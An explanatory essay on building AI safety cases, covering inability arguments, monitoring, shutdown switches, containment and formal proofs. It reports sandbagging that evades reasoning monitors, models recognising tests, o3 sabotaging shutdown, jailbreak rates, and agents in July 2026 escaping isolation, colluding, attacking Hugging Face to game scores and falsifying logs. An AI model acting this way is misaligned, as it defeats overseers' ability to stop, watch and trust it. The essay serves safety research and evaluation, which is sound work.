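The amateur might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, and the junior professional has one to three years' experience. In each practice task, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so a program can mark the answers. At most steps, Goemans and colleagues add a side-claim that the breakdown is complete or that the substitute is adequate. One such side-claim is that performance on the practice tasks predicts success in real attacks. They also attach defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. One defeater is that a company eager to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on.

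Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ways to cause harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That inference is weak if skilled criminals use the model to do routine work faster and attack more targets. They acknowledge that their template doesn't yet handle attacks that become larger or more frequent without becoming more skilled. Patchwork's claim 1 has the same gap.

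The division between conventional and novel attacks is also incomplete. Goemans and colleagues call the two "opposites" and therefore offer no evidence that together they cover every attack. But they define conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have described but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition.

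Feakins and colleagues found a different fault, in the support for the claim about novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues use an argument to break the claim about conventional attacks into smaller claims, but they give no argument linking the claim about novel attacks to its evidence. The three pieces of evidence are that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

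Adelard's rules for this notation let an author leave out an argument when the step is obvious, but this one isn't. Monitoring can detect a new kind of attack only once it has begun, so the evidence can't show that there is no risk of one. A writer who tried to supply the missing argument would have to change the claim:

- Claim: The developer will stop any new kind of attack before it does unacceptable damage.
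  - Argument: The damage builds up slowly enough for the developer to notice the attack, trace it to the model and take the model offline in time.
  - Evidence: The monitoring records, the revision procedure and the emergency procedure.
  - Assumption: The developer is willing to withdraw a profitable model.

Goemans and colleagues had already listed, as defeaters, the main reasons to doubt this version: harm may come faster than the developer can respond, and companies have strong reasons not to shut down a product. The missing argument is therefore more a fault in the claim than a failure to notice the danger. It still matters to a reviewer, because someone who reads only the claims would conclude that the developer had ruled out novel attacks.

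### Arguing from design to retirement

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers justify a finished model instead of arguing for its safety from design to retirement. A safety case that starts with the design can include decisions that tests of the finished model never reveal, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

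For Patchwork, such a case would include records like these:

| Stage | Decision | Record for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Leave hacking manuals out of the training data | What the filter removed, and a sample of what it missed |
| Design | Give the agent four tools rather than thirty | Why it needs each tool, and what harm each could do |
| Before release | Test the model and its safeguards | The evidence for claims 1 to 5 |
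| In use | Keep selling, restrict or suspend | Flaws found later in Patchwork's changes |
| Retirement | End access and delete stored copies | Proof that no customer's system still depends on the agent |

In their own worked case, Feakins and colleagues consider two dangers. A model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. The top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under each danger, they divide the argument into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence to each.

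A developer could reason step by step about a model's knowledge of weapons. Some of this knowledge will be in the training data, because there is too much data to remove it all. Training the model on people's judgements of its answers makes it less likely to share the knowledge but doesn't fully prevent it, so the developer adds training in reasoning about safety rules. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more work. That person also has to accept the training's side effects, such as making the model more likely to flatter users.

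This tells a reviewer more than a list of failed attacks, because it shows what the developer relied on at each stage. But the worked case is only an outline. Its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model, and it covers only two of many dangers. The comparison with aircraft works less well for deceptive alignment than for weapons knowledge. Aircraft engineers know which decisions make a wing strong, but researchers are still asking how far current training methods encourage deception, so a developer can record every training decision accurately without knowing which ones mattered.

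The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had already accepted much of the principle. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that a safety case could cover a training context as well as a deployment. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document. They want developers to sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and save evidence as they go. They also recommend that developers track measurements linked to the claims after release, as UL 4600 does for driverless cars.

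*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues that accompanied a longer paper from the institute, gives examples of people using a safety case at different times. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with robbing a bank could consult the unfinished case. If someone later publishes a way round the model's safeguards, the response team could check whether the case had allowed for it.

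Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but find them too brief, and judging by the published examples, they are right. Goemans and colleagues, like Clymer and colleagues, concentrate on deployment, though they say earlier decisions matter too. Among the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring and management after release. AISI described the hacking template as a proof of concept and said a full case would also have to cover areas such as safety culture and staff training. Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, had already co-written *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which sets out a broader approach of this kind and treats safety as both a technical and a social question.

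Researchers still disagree about whether to divide the case by stage. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (2025) by Hilton and colleagues includes the idea of a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at different stages affect one another, so a reviewer who sees each stage alone can't judge the whole. A developer could meet both needs by writing one case in successive editions, each of which accounts for the promises in the last. Suppose the developer of Patchwork promised in the first edition to keep hacking manuals out of the training data, and its engineers later found that the filter had missed half of them. The next edition would have to report this beside the model's score of 14 out of 200. Otherwise a reviewer would see a reassuring score without learning that the filter, one of the reasons for expecting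 it, had failed.

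## Showing that the system's abilities stay within a limit

A low score like Patchwork's 14 out of 200 is only one part of an inability argument. The developer also has to justify the choice of harm, abilities and stand-in tasks, show that testers drew out the model's best performance, and leave a margin below the limit. OpenAI released its most capable model, Astra, on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a real argument of this kind.

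The harm is that an expert uses Astra to develop a new and highly dangerous biological agent, or that Astra does all the engineering for one itself. Either ability would put the model at "Critical", the top level for biology in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI thinks the main obstacles to such work include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Testing the second directly would be dangerous, so the company used four prediction problems whose answers scientists had already measured in the laboratory:

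| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's limit |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

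For the last three problems, testers also ran a version of Astra that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Astra stayed within all four limits, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical for biology.

The reasoning runs backwards along a chain:

able to cause the harm ⇒ has the ability ⇒ passes the tests,

so a model that doesn't pass the tests can't cause the harm. The logic is valid, but either link can break. The first breaks if someone could cause the harm without the ability that the tests measure. OpenAI acknowledges that its problems are less directly relevant to weapons than real design work would be, and that the limits were difficult to set. For the last three, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

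The second link in the argument doesn't hold if the model has the ability but fails the test anyway. A failure shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, didn't get the model to succeed. A pass is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound on potential capabilities" because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Arguing that a model lacks an ability requires an upper bound, so the developer has to supply evidence about the quality of the testing as well as the scores.

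### Getting the best out of the model

Training a model to refuse can make it seem less capable than it is. In one of OpenAI's tests for the lower, "High" level of biological risk, Astra was given 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. It got 63% right, well below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI used as its limit. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the limit. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution, but it can't correct for vague or weak answers that nobody recognises as refusals.

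Testers can also stop too soon. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. From these results alone, a developer could have argued that Astra couldn't break into well-protected systems.

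OpenAI's own experts let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and its highest level of reasoning effort, but gave it no hints about where to look. After 29 hours it had broken into a widely used browser. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two groups attacked different targets, so their results don't show how much the extra effort mattered. But a browser test limited to one day would have ended before Astra broke in.

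The number of attempts matters too. In Irregular's tests of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average but solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. An attacker who can check the result may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A safety case that uses a 5% success rate as evidence that a model is weak should also state how many attempts an attacker could make.

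### A model that fails on purpose

Testers usually assume that a model is performing as well as it can, but it may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI measured how well Astra could sandbag on request, using 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects with three attempts at each. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when testers told it to do badly. If a regulator had set the limit at 75%, the instruction alone would have moved Astra from above the limit to below it.

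Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers may not reliably reveal deliberate underperformance. OpenAI had a second model check Astra's reasoning for signs of this. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately failed. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. On 50 programming tasks, the monitor never caught Astra. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice, which checks a model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught 2.1% of the cases on the programming tasks and almost none on the questions. If Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

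Testers told Astra to do this, so the experiment shows that the model can hide its abilities but gives no reason to think it does so without being told to. The finding still weakens inability arguments about any model with the same skill. These arguments are appealing partly because they don't depend on what the model is trying to do. If a model can deliberately fail in a convincing way, the developer also has to argue that it wasn't trying to fail, which is a trustworthiness argument.

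A surprisingly low score deserves an explanation for the same reason. On an older test of picking out proteins that bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0%, while its weaker predecessor had scored 7.6%. OpenAI was already retiring that test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had inferred from a software setting's name that each question had only one right answer. The fall may well have an innocent explanation, but a reviewer can't tell from the score.

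Further training on the test tasks is a partial remedy for a model that holds back. If testers reward the model for every correct answer, it will probably start to improve, unless it avoids correct answers so consistently that there is nothing to reward. The method works best on tasks whose answers a program can mark, and it requires far more resources than asking questions.

### A model that recognises the test

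A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it realises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra in six artificial situations. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

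By the formula for trials that a model recognises, a rate of 50.6% would cut the number of informative trials roughly in half. The true rate could be higher, because Apollo could count only the suspicions of being tested that Astra wrote down. Britain's AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before, but a model that can solve such problems without written reasoning could also recognise a test without writing that down.

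Making tests more realistic helps keep a system from recognizing them. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of them. When another model compared real and simulated continuations, it identified Astra's simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

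This works for ordinary behaviour because developers have plenty of ordinary work to copy. It is much less useful for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's programmers don't ask for help with pathogens in their normal work, so a tester checking whether the model could give such help has to ask an unusual question, which looks like a test.

### A case that a model cannot scheme

Google DeepMind tried to turn these worries into abilities that testers could measure. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) argued that a model that schemes, secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, would need two abilities to succeed. The first is stealth, the ability to get round the people overseeing it. The second is situational awareness, the ability to understand and use facts about itself and its surroundings. They wrote five tests of stealth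 and eleven of situational awareness, and argued that a model that failed these tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the leading models they tested in 2025 showed a worrying level of either ability.

An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require knowing a model's goals. But sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a particular problem here, because a model that could fail these tests convincingly would have the stealth that its low score suggested it lacked. The argument is therefore most credible for models that are also bad at simpler kinds of concealment, and for a series of models whose scores rise gradually.

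Newer models no longer fail so completely. In early 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other tests were uneven, and it stayed below the company's alert level.

OpenAI used different tests for Astra that measured related skills. In one, researchers asked models to follow an arbitrary rule about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In another, testers told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor with access only to Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When testers also told Astra that such a monitor was in use, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed some of the attacks.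 A monitor with access to Astra's actions as well still caught every successful attack.

A developer could use these results to argue that Astra can't hide from a monitor with access to everything the model does, but that claim depends on the monitor as much as on the model. The results hardly support the broader claim that Astra is incapable of stealth.

### Abilities that grow faster than the tests

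Even a sound inability argument covers only one model at one time, so a developer who wants it to cover later versions needs a margin. The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

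If abilities double every *d* months and a safety case has to cover updates for *T* months, the first version needs to be below the limit by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

With *d* at 3.6, this is about 3.2 for six months and 10 for a year. If the limit were an eight-hour task, the first version would need to manage tasks of no more than about two and a half hours to stay within the limit for six months. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that nobody updates, although users may still find ways to improve its performance.

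The measurements are too rough to use such a margin precisely. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Claude Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the set, so METR could estimate its time horizon only roughly, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set the limit at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model was below it. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over six months, the time horizon would grow about 3.2-fold at the first rate and 4.2-fold at the second.

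METR's update in November added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of them call for judgement, and models still do badly on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An inability argument may hold for longer on work like this, but the developer would have to express the limit as a panel's opinion, and another panel might disagree.

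Companies sometimes withhold the evidence, too. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A regulator would need to see the redacted parts, since an outside reader can't check how much the conclusions depend on them.

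### Able once, reliable never

A regulator who wants a predictable system needs to know what a model does every time, which most tests aren't designed to measure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly.

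The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

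Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, and kept only questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, but they do show that a developer can't infer reliability from a high score on single tries.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, a reviewer should look at the model's best result over many attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. If people depend on the task being tested, such as rejecting false invoices, the reviewer should look at the share of cases the model gets right on every attempt. A model that found a serious security flaw once in 20 attempts and overlooked a false invoice once in 50 would be too capable for one claim in its safety case and too unreliable for another.

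### When OpenAI could no longer rule out the ability

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

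OpenAI hadn't yet shown that Astra had the ability. It acted because it could no longer show that Astra lacked it, as a rule that presumes a system unsafe would require. Some training had already stopped for a different reason, the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so there were several pauses:

| Date in 2026 | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
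| 7 August | It paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It confirmed that Astra was Critical, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | It released Astra |

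OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company had put stronger barriers between its research computers and the internet, and had attacked its own systems to look for weaknesses. It had also extended automatic monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools, and required more evidence during training that models were behaving as intended. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

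The evidence for the Critical rating included the experts' successful attacks on the browser and operating system. Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used one it recalled from 2024 instead. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

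The episode shows that a company can stop costly work when an inability argument fails. But OpenAI chose the limit, ran the tests, wrote the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

In an earlier case, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A developer that assumes a model is incapable may leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage if the assumption is wrong. A reviewer should therefore ask which precautions depend on a claim that the model cannot do something, and what would happen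 if that claim were false.

### Keeping users away from an ability

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can still argue that users can't use it. For Astra, OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Staff and software look for suspicious accounts, which the company can restrict or close. Only approved users have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

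Researchers call an input that gets round a model's refusals a jailbreak. The published results are better for Astra than for its predecessor, at some cost to people with harmless requests:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused biology requests that the testing group SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
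| Allowed biology requests that SecureBio considered harmless | 99% | 95.3% |
| Followed malicious instructions hidden in other material at least once in 15 attempts, in tests by the security firm Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection on its own. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59%. The figure for hacking describes the model without the other layers, and the whole system did better. OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks and let them see which layer had blocked each attempt, information ordinary attackers don't have. None of them found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company says it has put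 measures in place against them.

OpenAI expects that any model built with today's methods will have some jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. The safety case should then state how hard they are to find, for example that a skilled team would need several months to find one and that the developer would notice and fix it within days. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. That is useful evidence of effort, but a clever attacker may find a method that takes less.

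An attacker may also split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps across several accounts. OpenAI includes this in its list of threats. A filter that judges one answer at a time can't detect it, so the developer has to show that it can link the steps across accounts.

Astra's results for approved users show how much ability the ordinary safeguards hold back. Under those safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in which security staff ask for a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, compared with 92% for users OpenAI had vetted. The limit therefore depends largely on whom OpenAI approves and how well those users protect their accounts. OpenAI requires individuals to turn on extra account security before they get this access.

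Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, but the models refused, so Hugging Face switched to an open-source Chinese model. A regulator who looked only at the refusal rate would count those refusals as successes. The safety case should also report how often safeguards block legitimate work, because people who are blocked may switch to a model with no safeguards.

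### What mathematical proof can add

Some researchers want stronger assurance than any test can give. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers should prove safety mathematically. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
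- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

The town council's payment agent could have such a proof. The world model would describe the bank's software and the messages that the agent can send it. The specification would be that total payments never exceed £20,000 in a day. The verifier would check that no sequence of messages can make the software pay more. The proof would cover every message the AI model could send, so nobody would need to understand the model itself.

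Engineers already use proofs where they can describe a system completely. They have proved that the core of one operating system follows its specification, and that some small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions give the right kind of advice over a whole range of inputs. A proof covers every case in its description, including those an attacker would search for, whereas even 3 million trials without a failure can't rule out a rare one.

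The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is correct. Whether a program exceeds a number is a mathematical question, but whether a paragraph would help someone make a pathogen depends on biology, the reader's skill and the equipment available. People learn these things by observation and may be wrong about them. If the model is wrong, a proof based on it gives no protection, even if the reasoning is flawless. For example, the council's proof would fail if the bank had a second payment system that nobody had included in the model.

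Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. A developer can make the world model cautious, by allowing for a range of possibilities where the facts are uncertain, and can shut the system down if events depart from the world model's predictions. This is practical for a power station or a payment system. For a public chatbot, a world model cautious enough to be true might rule out most useful answers, and someone would still have to define "harm" precisely enough for a computer to check.

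AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and, in Lean 4, a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean 4 is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Work that once took specialists years may soon be practical for ordinary software. If a small, trusted program can check a proof, it matters much less who or what wrote it.

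This helps with the verifier, which was already the most mathematical component. AI could also draft world models and specifications, but a proof checker can't be used to check whether a description of the world is accurate. Mathematicians had already agreed on the equations in the Navier–Stokes problem, whereas there are no agreed equations for how a conversation leads to a cyberattack.

Proofs that take little work to produce may be most useful for the ordinary software around a model. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses to help isolate its models, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken through one. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on any one of them, but the result shows how quickly tested software can become inadequate. Developers could use AI to rewrite such components and prove that the new versions lack whole classes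 of flaw, though the proof would hold only if the hardware works as described. For Patchwork, the evidence for claim 2, that no copy can reach a computer outside its workspace, could then be largely a proof, but claim 1, that the model can't help an amateur attack computer systems as well as a junior professional could, would still depend on the 200 practice tasks.

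## Showing that people can stop, correct and contain the system

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the safety case has to rest on control. Each part of control needs its own claim. For Patchwork, the fictional agent that repairs business software, the four claims might look like this:

| Part of control | Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
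| Stop | The manager on duty can halt every copy within a minute | Unannounced drills, and a list of running copies checked against the computers' own records | One copy that keeps running, or that nobody had listed |
| Watch | The monitor flags 99% of harmful actions within ten minutes | Harmful actions that testers plant among ordinary work | A higher rate of misses, in tests or in use |
| Contain | No copy can exchange data with anything outside its workspace | Inspection of the barriers, and attacks on them by the strongest models available | One message that gets across |
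| Correct | After retraining, a known fault appears in fewer than 1% of new cases | Tests on kinds of case that the developer left out of the training | A higher rate in an unfamiliar setting |

The claims that people can stop and contain the system apply to every copy of it, so a single counterexample disproves them. The other two claims are about rates, so a reviewer has to count cases to check them.

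### Stopping every copy

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch for the company's research computers, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. Control Room marks the job as ended, and when the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay occurs because that software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers.

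A reviewer can test all of this with a stopwatch, including what happens when someone unplugs the switch. But the 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to stop the system. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes an incident with a much longer delay. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had meant to keep offline sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours, and a 35-second switch would account for less than 0.5% of that delay.

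In August OpenAI had set a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams couldn't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, the teams took several times longer than the rule allowed. By November the company's procedure was to stop the work automatically whenever the monitor detected that a model had reached the internet. This removes the slowest step in responding to that kind of alert, while people still judge alerts that are harder to interpret.

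Even 35 seconds can be a long delay when stopping a large group of agents. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each agent in a group that size acted once every five seconds, the group would take 70,000 actions before the switch worked.

The switch also stops only the model's output. A program that an agent has already started may keep running, and an email it has sent will still arrive. A claim that people can stop the system should therefore cover whatever the agent has set in motion and identify where copies of the model are. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, while the models that customers use are taken offline through separate arrangements. Neither would stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

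### Whether the model lets people stop it

A shutdown switch is a weaker safeguard if the model can interfere with it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested for such interference in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When they instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

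Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions conflicted, since the model had been asked both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried its own clearer wording, which reduced the resistance but didn't end it in every model.

The dispute is mainly about motive, and the reply is persuasive on that point because a model can resist shutdown just to finish its task, without any wish to survive. The reply is less reassuring for a safety case. Real instructions are often ambiguous, so a developer who relies on the model's cooperation would have to show that it complies however a customer words the task. A developer with a switch outside the model's reach can make a much simpler argument. OpenAI's switch works in the software that runs the model,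 so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on a stop function in each researcher's program. The developer then has to show that the agent can't reach that software, which is a claim about containment.

### Watching, and the cost of false alarms

A monitor's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and ten of them include a serious attempt to do harm. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about ten would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the company would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days.

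Companies therefore check in stages. At OpenAI, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. In the example, a second stage that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones would leave about 100 false alarms a day, few enough for a small team to review. It would also lower the share of harmful sessions caught from 99% to 94%. A safety case should give the rate for the whole process, including the human reviewers, who may become less careful after seeing so many false alarms.

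Monitors increasingly need to examine whole sessions, because each step of a harmful plan can look harmless on its own. After incidents with a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI stopped using the model internally for a time and rebuilt the safeguards to check the full sequence of actions.

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, expects reading a model's words to become less effective at catching problems. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this, since a monitor that caught almost all the deliberate mistakes of Astra's predecessor missed most of Astra's. A detection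 rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

### What the July break-in showed about isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from each other and the internet. Both forms of isolation failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. Over roughly five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

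Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Developers testing containment should therefore include impossible tasks. An agent with a solvable task has little reason to look for a way out, so barriers that hold during ordinary work may not have been seriously tested.

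The agents also achieved things together that none could have managed alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task for the benefit of the group. A developer who had tested agents one at a time would have underestimated them. Arithmetic points the same way. Patchwork's evidence for claim 2 included 500 failed attempts to get out of a workspace. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6% per attempt. If 1,200 copies each made one independent attempt at that rate, the chance that at least one got out would be

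1 − (1 − 0.006)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

The 500 failures don't show that the true rate is that high, but they can't support a claim that no copy will ever escape. The developer needs to support that claim with an argument about the design of the barriers.

There were warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July. An internal service that the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞. The investigation didn't prevent the attack.

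The break-in also weakened the evidence from monitoring. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some false records, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but a monitor that reads an agent's log is useful only if the agent can't alter the log. A safety case should therefore include evidence that the agent can't do this.

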